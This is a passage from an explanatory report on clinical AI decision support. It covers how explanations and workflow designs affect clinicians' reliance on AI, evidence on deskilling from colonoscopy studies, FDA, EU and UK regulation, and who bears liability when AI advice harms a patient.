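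In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should stop asking LLMs to give users reasons for their answers. They say the written steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and that text resembling human reasoning encourages people to defer to it.

The second point fits the results from the public. The first matters less to a doctor who treats each step as a claim to check. If the assistant reports that the patient has had no operations, and the patient says she had one three weeks ago, the doctor has found an error whether or not the assistant used that claim to produce the list. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites research suggesting that being able to verify a claim themselves predicts people's reliance better than having an explanation does.

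In the breathless patient's case, a good explanation could therefore be very short. It would list the main facts the assistant used, link each one to its place in the record, and note anything the assistant couldn't read. A note such as "One scanned letter not processed" would help the doctor more than a page of fluent argument about COPD.

### Matching the design to the decision

Most of this evidence comes from vignettes, and few experiments combined several designs. A hospital should use the table as a starting point and test the design it chooses with planted errors.

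| Type of decision | Design to try first | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a symptom with dangerous causes, when there are a few minutes to think | Doctor and software answer separately, then the software shows what she left out | Extra time, and entries typed only to unlock the answer |
| Responding to an emergency in which delay is dangerous | Software alerts first, with the facts behind the alert | The alert becomes the doctor's first impression |
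| Choosing a dose or an amount of fluid | One clear recommendation that the doctor can adjust | She may accept a poor recommendation unchanged |
| Using a tool that is weaker for some kinds of patient | Results on similar past cases, and "not assessed" when the tool is unsure | Too few similar cases, or a blank that staff read as normal |
| Routine, low-risk tasks at which the tool has proved accurate | Software first, with no forced step and regular checks on a sample | Staff stop noticing rare errors |

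## Keeping clinicians able to work without the tool

Asking a doctor to answer before she sees the software's suggestion helps only if she can still reach a good answer herself. She also needs that ability when the software is unavailable. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Catherine Menon gives cyber-attacks and compromised IT systems as examples of why AI support might suddenly disappear. Hospitals also choose to stop using tools. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, describes a three-month trial of polyp-detecting software at her own institution, Stanford. The software made no significant difference, and the unit didn't continue using it.

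Clinicians also need their skills while the tool is working, because someone has to notice its errors. A clinician whose skills are fading will correct fewer of those errors, even if the tool stays the same.

### Losing a skill, never acquiring it and learning it wrongly

Five years after the emergency department in the running example introduces its assistant, a consultant who used to think of a clot immediately might wait for the list. A junior doctor who has always had the list might never have learned to build her own. Another might have read hundreds of lists for patients with COPD, few of which mentioned a clot, and concluded that clots are rare in such patients.

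If the assistant were unavailable, all three might miss the clot in the breathless patient. The consultant has lost a skill and might recover it with practice. The junior who never learned to build a list needs teaching. Her colleague needs to unlearn something, and may be the hardest to identify because he feels confident. *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (Berzin, 2025) similarly distinguishes losing skills from adopting an AI's errors.

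Researchers can detect a loss of skill by comparing the same clinicians' unaided work before and after they start using a tool. To find out whether trainees are failing to acquire a skill, they have to compare people who trained with the tool to those who trained without it. Most direct evidence of both kinds comes from colonoscopy.

### The Polish study

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The AI software marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination.

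*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software then came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The paper compares unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the change. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

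| | Examinations | Found an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Across the 1,443 unaided examinations, the rate fell by 6.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at every centre, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about six per 100 examinations.

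Budzyń and colleagues suspect that endoscopists who get used to the software become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the software was on.

The table's last row doesn't fit this explanation well. Even with the AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before they had it, although that difference could be due to chance. They may have searched less carefully whether or not the software was on, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

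### Whether the AI caused the fall

The mix of patients changed after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that the extra work could have lowered detection by leaving doctors tired or short of time. The study can't rule this out because, as Zhou points out, it has no data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel.

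Budzyń and colleagues accept that the suspension may have distorted their results. They reply that they adjusted for differences between the patients, including age and sex, and that the later group contained more men, who tend to have more adenomas. That group was also slightly younger, which would lower the rate. However, the adjustment could not fully account for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for 35% of patients before the AI was introduced and 40% afterwards.

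Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the endoscopists may have changed their habits instead. The researchers chose short periods so that the endoscopists' skills would have little time to change for other reasons. A change of habit would harm patients just as much while it lasted, but it should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

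Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. The rate fell by 12.1 points at the centre where it started highest, at 39.7%, and by much less at the two centres where it started lowest. The researchers acknowledge that an unusually good three months is often followed by more ordinary ones.

Several groups of doctors, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), wrote to the journal about the study. In their reply, the researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating and said that the field needs high-quality studies to determine whether the effect is real. The most useful addition would be a set of centres that never received the AI. If rates at those centres had also fallen over the same winter, the AI would be an unlikely explanation for the decline.

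### A larger trial that measured something else

A study at the US Veterans Health Administration (VHA) did have such a comparison. In *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues (2026) randomly chose which facilities received AI devices and analysed more than 334,000 colonoscopies. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities with the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 without them.

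The VA study is good evidence that making AI available helps endoscopists find more adenomas, but it provides little evidence about their unaided skill. The researchers had no record of which examinations used the AI. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, about three-quarters of the 124 endoscopists surveyed said they used it in more than 80% of screening and surveillance examinations.

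The facilities' overall rate could easily hide a loss of skill. Suppose endoscopists used the AI in 80% of examinations and found adenomas in 57% of those. An overall rate of 54.9% would then mean they found adenomas in only 46.5% of the rest, about four points below their starting rate. Dominitz and colleagues describe deskilling as undetermined.

Budzyń and colleagues had suggested that earlier trials might exaggerate the benefit of AI, because exposure to it could have made endoscopists in the unaided group perform worse. The VHA result helps address this concern, because the comparison facilities didn't have the devices and AI still showed a benefit.

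### Studies that found no loss

The most direct contrary evidence comes from Norway. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

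| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first and last periods. The experienced group's adjusted results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a small rise. A loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is quite possible.

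The less experienced endoscopists' results are harder to interpret. These endoscopists were on average 17 months further into the study by the last period, so ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was gone.

Both studies may be right. When researchers measured the Polish endoscopists' unaided work, the endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling might fade once the tool has gone. That would reassure a hospital giving up a tool for good, but a hospital whose system crashes overnight is more like the Polish case, because its staff were using AI the day before. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, which a less attentive endoscopist may miss first.

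Like the Polish study, a three-year study at one Japanese centre measured how endoscopists performed without AI while they were still using it for other examinations. It found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, put AI in half of the examination rooms and analysed 4,712 matched colonoscopies. In the rooms without AI, endoscopists who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. Over three years, however, endoscopists could have improved for other reasons. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the findings reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the software.

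In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) interpret the same data less favourably. Endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. Henry and East suggest that the software may distract people with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that endoscopists would hardly need software to see these cancers, which averaged about 2 centimetres across, and that unmeasured differences between the patients are a more likely cause. That seems right, but such differences could also have affected the study's reassuring result.

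### Trainees and the endoscopists who switch it off

People who learn with AI might never develop the skill. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that an editorial published with the VHA study warns that AI could be a crutch, hiding a trainee's weakness until someone takes the AI away. The one study that has followed such trainees into unaided practice suggests otherwise.

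*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In each person's first 1,000 unaided examinations after training, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the other group in 30.3%. The AI-trained group also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel in each examination. Orzeszko and colleagues think checking the software's frequent alerts taught them to be thorough.

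This result is less certain than the 6,000 examinations suggest, because each group had only three endoscopists. Endoscopists vary a great deal in skill, so the better ones could have ended up in the same group by chance. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which pooled five trials, concludes that AI helps trainees while they use it, and that the priority for research is how it affects their later work without it.

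How much skill clinicians could lose probably depends on how much of their work they hand over to the tool. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists for *When AI Meets Expertise* (2026). Early-career endoscopists often responded to every alert. Those in mid-career mostly did their own searching and used the AI as a backup, while most late-career endoscopists found it distracting and stopped using it.

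The interviews didn't measure anyone's skill, and 13 people are too few to show a pattern by age. But the interviews do suggest one reason results differ between hospitals. An experienced endoscopist who switches the software off can't come to depend on it, but the Polish endoscopists didn't have that choice on AI days.

### How many examinations it takes to detect a fall

A hospital might hope to settle the matter by watching its own clinicians' figures. The standard formula gives the number of examinations needed in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a real change, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance:

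*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the detection rates before and after. For the fall in Poland from 28.4% to 22.4%, the numerator is 7.85 × (0.203 + 0.174), or about 2.96. Dividing by 0.06² gives about 820 unaided examinations in each period.

| Fall from a starting rate of 28.4% | Unaided examinations needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 12 points | About 190 |
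| 6 points | About 820 |
| 3 points | About 3,430 |

An endoscopist who did 200 unaided examinations a year would need four years of them before the AI arrived and four years after to detect a fall like the Polish one. Over a shorter period, her figures could reveal only a much larger fall. The 19 Polish endoscopists averaged about 76 unaided examinations each across both periods combined. A department can pool its clinicians' results, but the pooled rate won't show whether everyone got a little worse or a few people got much worse. The department will also need more examinations than the formula gives if some clinicians change much more than others.

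The calculation also weakens the Norwegian result. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 examinations per group in each period to detect a rise from 30% to 35%, but the formula gives about 1,370. Neither group reached that number, so the lack of a significant change is only moderate evidence that nothing changed.

Emergency departments would find a decline in skill even harder to detect because dangerous diagnoses are rarer. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of clots that unaided doctors find would take about 290 patients with clots in each period. The department in the running example sees about 200 such patients a year, and its doctors would have to treat them all without the assistant. Thirty doctors each working through ten simulated cases would provide as many answers in a few weeks.

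### Ways to protect skills, and whether anyone has tested them

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, in routine work or simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In a letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov propose AI-free sessions and formal skill assessments for trainees. Barkun and colleagues want early-career endoscopists to practise both with and without AI, and hospitals to track how much people rely on it.

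These are sensible ideas, but no trial appears to have shown that any of them preserves unaided skill in clinicians who use AI.

| Measure | What the evidence shows so far |
|---|---|
| Regular sessions without AI | Untested as a remedy, with conflicting results from places where people already alternated |
| Simulation | Helps beginners learn, but untested as protection against deskilling |
| Separate audits | Can reveal a large fall across a department, but can't prevent one |
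| Trainees answer before seeing the AI's output | Tested for its effect on the case at hand, but not on later skill |

The Polish study casts doubt on the first measure. Its endoscopists did 47% of their later examinations without AI, far more than any hospital is likely to schedule as practice, and their unaided rate still fell. If AI caused that fall, time without the tool isn't enough alone. But the Japanese endoscopists also alternated between working with and without AI, and they showed no decline. Practice may work better if someone tells clinicians afterwards what they missed, though that also needs testing.

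AI-free sessions also have a drawback for patients. If AI raises adenoma detection by 4.2 percentage points, as it did at the VHA, then for every 1,000 patients examined without it, about 42 will leave with adenomas that the AI would have helped to find. Practising on simulators avoids this problem. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which simulator training improved trainees' early colonoscopies and the skills lasted for several months, but that research was about training beginners rather than maintaining experts' skills.

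Making trainees commit to an answer before they see the tool's, a form of cognitive forcing, gives them practice without depriving the patient of the tool. If the emergency department stores each doctor's own list of diagnoses, it can also check over time whether the lists are getting worse. These lists may be worse than what the doctors could produce alone, because people may try less hard when they know help is coming. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which people detected less when they expected AI support.

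Until someone runs the trials, a hospital could reasonably start by storing clinicians' first answers and giving them a set of simulated cases each year, neither of which harms patients. It should run the simulated cases once before introducing the tool, because it can't measure a later loss of skill without a baseline.

### Skills that clinicians can afford to lose

Preserving every skill would be wasteful. Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation" to "deskilling" and compare AI to calculators and autopilot. An endoscopist who spends less effort scanning each frame for polyps can spend more on exposing the hidden folds of the bowel, since neither she nor the software can see a growth the camera hasn't reached. The researchers argue that reallocation becomes unsafe only when an institution fails to keep the human skills it needs for when the AI is unavailable, degraded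 or misleading.

Medicine has let skills shrink before. In the UK, testing for human papillomavirus replaced the microscope as the first step in cervical screening. According to a review by Heudel, Crochet and Filori, the number of samples staff examined under the microscope then fell by 80 to 85%, and the number of laboratories fell from 45 to eight. The UK kept the skill but had fewer places to train new staff in it.

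Jason Dominitz, who led the VHA study, compares AI to blind-spot indicators in cars. In an interview with GI & Hepatology News, he asks whether drivers who depend on the indicators have more accidents without them, but also what it means if the technology prevents accidents in the first place.

Suppose AI raises adenoma detection from 50.7% to 54.9%, but unaided detection falls by six points, to 44.7%, and the AI is unavailable for 2% of examinations. Over 10,000 examinations, endoscopists would find adenomas in about 5,470 patients, compared with 5,070 if the hospital had never bought the AI. The AI would then be worth using even if it caused real deskilling. But if people using the AI do worse than they used to do without it, as may have happened in Poland, there is no gain to offset the loss of skill.

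So a hospital can let a skill fade if clinicians using the tool get better results than they did before they had it, and if patients can safely wait or go elsewhere when the tool fails. Somebody also has to keep enough skill to check a sample of the tool's work, and the tool has to work on dangerous cases as well as common ones. The VHA's devices, for instance, didn't improve the detection of sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancer, so endoscopists still have to find those themselves.

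Most colonoscopies can wait a day or two if an AI system goes down, but a woman who arrives at the emergency department short of breath needs care right away. Her doctors need to be able to consider a blood clot without the AI assistant, however good it becomes.

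## What regulators require and who answers for a mistake

Regulators also depend on clinicians being able to catch a tool's errors. American law exempts some software from device regulation if a clinician can review the reasons for its advice. The European Union requires makers of riskier tools to design them for human oversight, and the UK plans to rewrite its rules. If a patient is harmed, a court may have to decide whether the clinician checked the tool's advice with reasonable care.

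### The American exemption for decision support

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a maker to get clearance or approval before selling software that counts as a medical device. The FDA doesn't review other software as a device, so a hospital may be the first to test it independently.

Congress drew the line in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software is exempt if it meets all four of these conditions:

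1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations to make the decision.

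The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January to replace a 2022 version, and reissued it on 29 January. It isn't legally binding, but makers can use it to see which products the agency means to regulate.

The first condition rules out software that analyses medical images, even if it only sharpens a scan or measures something on it. The third rules out tools that advise patients or their carers. Other products can lose the exemption through a small change, as these pairs of examples from the FDA show.

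| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA regulates it as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours |
| Suggests a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Suggests a care pathway for back pain after an injury |
| Drafts a report from a radiologist's findings | Analyses the scan to produce the findings |

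**Single recommendations.** Under the third condition, software may inform a clinician's judgement but not direct it. The FDA still holds that software that gives one specific answer fails this condition. But it now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes this as a relaxation of the 2022 position.

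One of the FDA's examples is software much like the assistant in the running example. The software lists possible diagnoses based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results, and may show just one if the alternatives are highly improbable. But the software itself may estimate how improbable they are. An assistant that hasn't processed the letter about the knee replacement could rate a clot as highly improbable and show only a COPD flare-up.

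Requiring a list wouldn't necessarily be safer, since radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment followed wrong advice most often when it came as a list.

**Urgent decisions and automation bias.** Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA now considers urgency under the fourth condition instead of the third, because a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the software's reasons. The FDA now discusses automation bias under the fourth condition too, covering errors of both commission and omission and warning that urgency makes the bias worse.

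The result is much the same as before, since software for urgent decisions still counts as a device. Covington notes that the FDA hasn't explained which decisions are "time critical", and National Law Review points out that the term could cover many healthcare settings.

The invented assistant would therefore probably be a device in the emergency department, but the same software could be exempt if its maker intended it for a clinic treating long-term breathlessness. A hospital that bought it for the clinic and then used it in the emergency department would be making urgent decisions with software that neither the maker nor the FDA had assessed for that purpose.

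### Being able to review is not the same as reviewing

The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by explaining in plain language who the software is for, what information it needs, and how they developed and tested it. For each patient, the software should also show relevant unknowns, such as missing or corrupted data. A maker that followed this advice would design the assistant to warn the doctor when it hadn't processed a scanned letter.

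This information makes a review possible but doesn't ensure one. The Lahore doctors could check each of ChatGPT's suggestions against the vignette, but flawed suggestions lowered their scores.

The condition also covers only the recommendations the software presents. If the assistant leaves out pulmonary embolism, it gives no reasons, and the doctor has nothing to review. A warning about missing data would help if the assistant hadn't read a relevant letter, but not if it had read the letter and still ranked embolism too low to list.

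The FDA's discussion of time covers how urgent each decision is, but not how many decisions a clinician has to make. Workload also matters, because a doctor with 30 drafts to sign may have time to check any one of them but not all 30.

Some exempt software can also strongly affect a decision. The FDA's examples of functions that can qualify for exemption include drug-allergy warnings, screening reminders and patient summaries, and a summary may leave out an important operation.

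In the FDA's defence, it has to classify a product before hospitals use it, and it can't predict how each hospital will staff its night shift. Reviewing every program that gives allergy warnings would also delay simple, useful software. The agency does say that some makers may need to test their design with users to find out whether it meets the fourth condition.

A hospital shouldn't assume an exempt tool is low risk. It should ask the maker whether clinicians in those user tests saw any wrong outputs and, if so, how many they caught. If the maker has no such results, the hospital will have to run the test itself.

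### State laws on refusing to pay for care

Some American states regulate who makes a decision rather than which software they use. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health plans and insurers that decide whether care is medically necessary. It bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so, and they must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

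Under the ban, the software can still make recommendations, and insurers can still use it to approve care. Treating approvals and denials differently makes sense because a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment. Arizona and Texas passed their own limits on automated denials in 2025.

The duty to consider the individual patient is probably more useful than the requirement that a professional make the decision. UnitedHealth, for example, says only physicians deny coverage, so the dispute over nH Predict is largely about how they reach their decisions. But SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review. To find out whether a physician had really considered a case, an inspector would need records of what they opened and for how long.

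State laws also have limited reach because federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare. Medicare Advantage covers many of the older patients most likely to need rehabilitation after a hospital stay.

### The European Union's rules on human oversight

European device law has no equivalent exemption for software whose reasons a clinician can review. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs in class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before the maker can sell it. The class depends on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. An assistant that helps doctors diagnose breathlessness could belong in one of the highest classes, because missing a blood clot can be fatal.

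The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and requires an independent assessment. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse it, and stop the system.

Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to remain aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely on the system too much, especially when it gives information or recommendations for a human decision. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

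Awareness alone is a weak defence, since Skitka's students often followed wrong recommendations despite a warning that their aid could fail. Requiring overseers to have authority may be more effective. A nurse who needs a physician's permission to override a sepsis alert, as Melissa Beebe did in California, lacks the authority to oversee it alone. A European hospital with the same rule would have to assign oversight to someone who could reject the alert, and make sure that person was available at night.

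Makers can include the AI Act's requirements in the assessment they already need under device law, but it isn't always clear how the two laws apply together. Many products combine fixed rules with AI, and MedTech Europe, an industry association, has asked the European Commission whether the whole product then counts as AI or only some of its parts, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026).

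The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The duties apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to a separate list of high-risk uses that includes triage of emergency patients. The maker of a triage tool that is also a medical device may therefore have to comply by the earlier date.

The duties could change again, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to exempt medical devices from most of them and rely on device law instead. In the meantime, a hospital can write the main points of Article 14 into its contracts, for instance by requiring that a clinician can reject any output in one step and that the software records each rejection.

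### The United Kingdom's planned changes

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Makers can register products in the lowest-risk class, Class I, without an outside assessment. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that makers have themselves declared many AI products to be Class I, and that some of these products may need more oversight.

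As in the United States, software that writes summaries can fall outside the device rules. The MHRA doesn't regulate an ambient scribe as a device if it only transcribes, summarises conversations, drafts letters or suggests clinical codes for a clinician to review.

In September 2025 the MHRA set up the independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on new rules. The Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) sets out the main ones:

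- **Staged authorisation.** Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and its maker would have to show that it worked safely before getting fuller authorisation. The Commission compares this to the L-plates on a learner driver's car.
- **Continuous monitoring.** Checks on a device would continue throughout its working life.
- **Public information.** Patients could look up the safety record of a particular device, including reports of harm.
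- **Stronger enforcement.** The MHRA would get more powers to act against unsafe products. HTN adds that these could include fines for makers that break the law.

The Commission also wants makers to be able to agree changes to a model in advance, within limits, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, particularly welcomed a recommendation that the MHRA advise makers on human factors, meaning how people use a product in practice.

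Staged authorisation resembles Utah's schemes for AI prescriptions, in which physicians check every prescription at first and fewer later. The main risk is that good results under supervision may depend on the supervisors. If a tool makes 20 serious mistakes and clinicians catch 19, only one reaches patients. Regulators therefore need to count all the tool's mistakes, including those clinicians catch, and test whether clinicians will keep catching them once close supervision ends.

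The public's priorities may also conflict. The Commission's research partner, the Health Foundation, held workshops with 78 people, who made accuracy their top priority but also considered human oversight essential. If a tool is very accurate, a human reviewer may introduce more errors than they correct. Regulators would then have to decide whether people want oversight for its own sake or because they expect it to make care more accurate.

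On 6 October, the government accepted all 44 recommendations, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that this changes no laws immediately. Arnold & Porter report that a health bill would let the government create a licensing system in which the MHRA could assess devices itself, but later regulations would have to supply the details. For now, a hospital buying a tool must follow the existing rules.

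### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

An AI tool that meets every device rule can still harm a patient. Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, and NHS guidance quoted by Pulse Today describes liability for it as "complex and largely uncharted". In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group chaired by one of England's most senior judges, published a statement on how existing law would apply to harm from AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies that statement to medicine.

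In English courts, a clinician isn't negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion would support what they did. This test is named after the case *Bolam*. A later case, *Bolitho*, added that the opinion must withstand logical analysis, so a doctor can't escape liability just by showing that colleagues do the same.

Suppose the assistant omits pulmonary embolism and the doctor sends the breathless woman home, where the clot causes lasting harm. If every responsible doctor would have asked about recent surgery, this doctor was negligent, whatever the assistant listed. The woman must also show that proper care would probably have prevented the harm. That would require evidence that the question would have led to a scan and that earlier treatment would have worked.

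If responsible doctors would have relied on the list as she did, she wasn't negligent, and a claim that depends on her negligence fails. The patient could then try to sue the developer. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, people harmed by a defective product don't have to prove that its maker was careless. But the Act was written for physical goods, and Clyde & Co conclude that a chatbot may not count as a product, while AI built into a scanner might. The patient could therefore end up with no compensation, even though everyone agrees the software was wrong.

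The same test applies if the assistant suggests a clot and the doctor rejects it as a diagnosis. Even if the tool was right, that doesn't prove she was negligent, because a court has to judge her by what she could reasonably have known at the time. A doctor could also be negligent for not using AI at all. The taskforce's example is a radiologist who refuses, without a logical reason, to use a system that is effective at finding tumours.

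In theory, then, English law treats both mistakes alike. American mock jurors didn't in the experiment on missed brain bleeds. But judges decide almost all negligence claims in England, and nobody knows whether they would react as the jurors did.

American law is no clearer. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) describes uncertainty over who should set the rules for medical AI, who should validate it and who should pay when it goes wrong.

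### Whether those held responsible can control the risk

Medical Protection, which defends and indemnifies doctors against claims, argues that under current law, patients may accuse doctors of negligence for rejecting good advice from an AI tool. It also argues that doctors who follow bad advice may become a "liability sink", absorbing the blame for a system they didn't design and may not understand. Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) illustrates this with two invented cases.

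In the first, a GP follows software that wrongly recommends a higher dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for a woman who has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting. She has a serious bleed and needs surgery. In the second, software finds nothing wrong on a chest X-ray. A radiologist, reassured by this, misses a visible abnormality, and the patient later dies of lung cancer. Medical Protection says the developer should share the liability in both cases.

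The warfarin case supports the argument less than it seems to. The GP could have known about the recent illness and was trained to ask how it might affect the dose, so he had a realistic chance of catching the mistake.

The X-ray case is more persuasive. The radiologist could also see the evidence, but when software failed to mark cancers, experienced NHS readers found far fewer of them than they had found unaided. If software makes careful people more likely to miss a tumour, telling them to be careful won't fully control the risk. The developer can make the software miss fewer tumours, and the hospital can have radiologists read the image before they see the software's result.

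Medical Protection has a financial interest in moving costs to developers, because it supports doctors facing claims. Its warning that doctors could be "wholly liable" needs qualifying for NHS staff, because an NHS trust is liable for its employees' negligence. The trust also has a duty to patients that it can't pass on to a software supplier. NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS in England, thinks a claim is far more likely to be made against the NHS organisation than against the developer. Its schemes cover negligence involving AI.

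The table shows how this might work if the breathless woman came to harm in an NHS hospital and had a valid claim.

| What went wrong | Who could best have prevented it | Who would probably face the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The software couldn't read scanned letters, and the developer didn't disclose this | The developer | The hospital |
| The developer disclosed the problem, but the hospital ignored it | The hospital | The hospital |
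| The hospital gave doctors no time to check the record | The hospital | The hospital |
| The patient mentioned her operation, but the doctor ignored it | The doctor | The hospital, as the doctor's employer |

So in financial terms, the hospital is more likely than the doctor to become the liability sink. That is partly fair, because the hospital chooses the tool, trains the staff and sets their workload. But in the first row, it would pay for a fault it might have had no way of finding.

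A complaint can still damage a doctor's career even if someone else pays the compensation, and NHS Resolution's schemes don't pay to defend a clinician against criminal charges of gross negligence. Doctors in private practice need their own cover. American doctors are often more exposed because patients commonly sue them by name.

Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, describes a similar mismatch in regulation. Regulators and national laboratories can check some things centrally, and hospitals can check whether a tool works locally. But much of the remaining work goes to the clinician, who has to make sure the tool is safe for each patient at the time it is used. Price argues that physicians are poorly prepared for this work, and that giving them final responsibility doesn't reflect how modern medicine works.

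Price's argument is compatible with clinicians having some responsibility. The doctor may be the only one who hears the breathless woman mention her operation, and a rule that excused the doctor for ignoring it would make patients less safe. But a regulator shouldn't count a doctor's check as a safeguard without evidence that doctors using the tool catch its errors.

The National Commission shares some of these concerns. Medical Protection welcomed the Commission's recognition of the liability-sink risk and its view that professionals shouldn't answer for risks they can't realistically manage, but was disappointed that it made no specific recommendation to change product liability law, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* reports that between 77% and 88% of respondents in each group to the Commission's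 earlier call for evidence said the liability framework was insufficient or had significant gaps. People with a complaint are more likely to answer such calls, so the figures don't represent clinicians or patients in general.

### Ways to share the liability

Medical Protection wants the UK to treat AI systems as products and hold their makers strictly liable for defects. The EU is about to do this through its new Product Liability Directive, which explicitly covers software and which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. A court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if this is likely and the technical complexity of the case makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove. Developers can't use contracts to avoid this liability.

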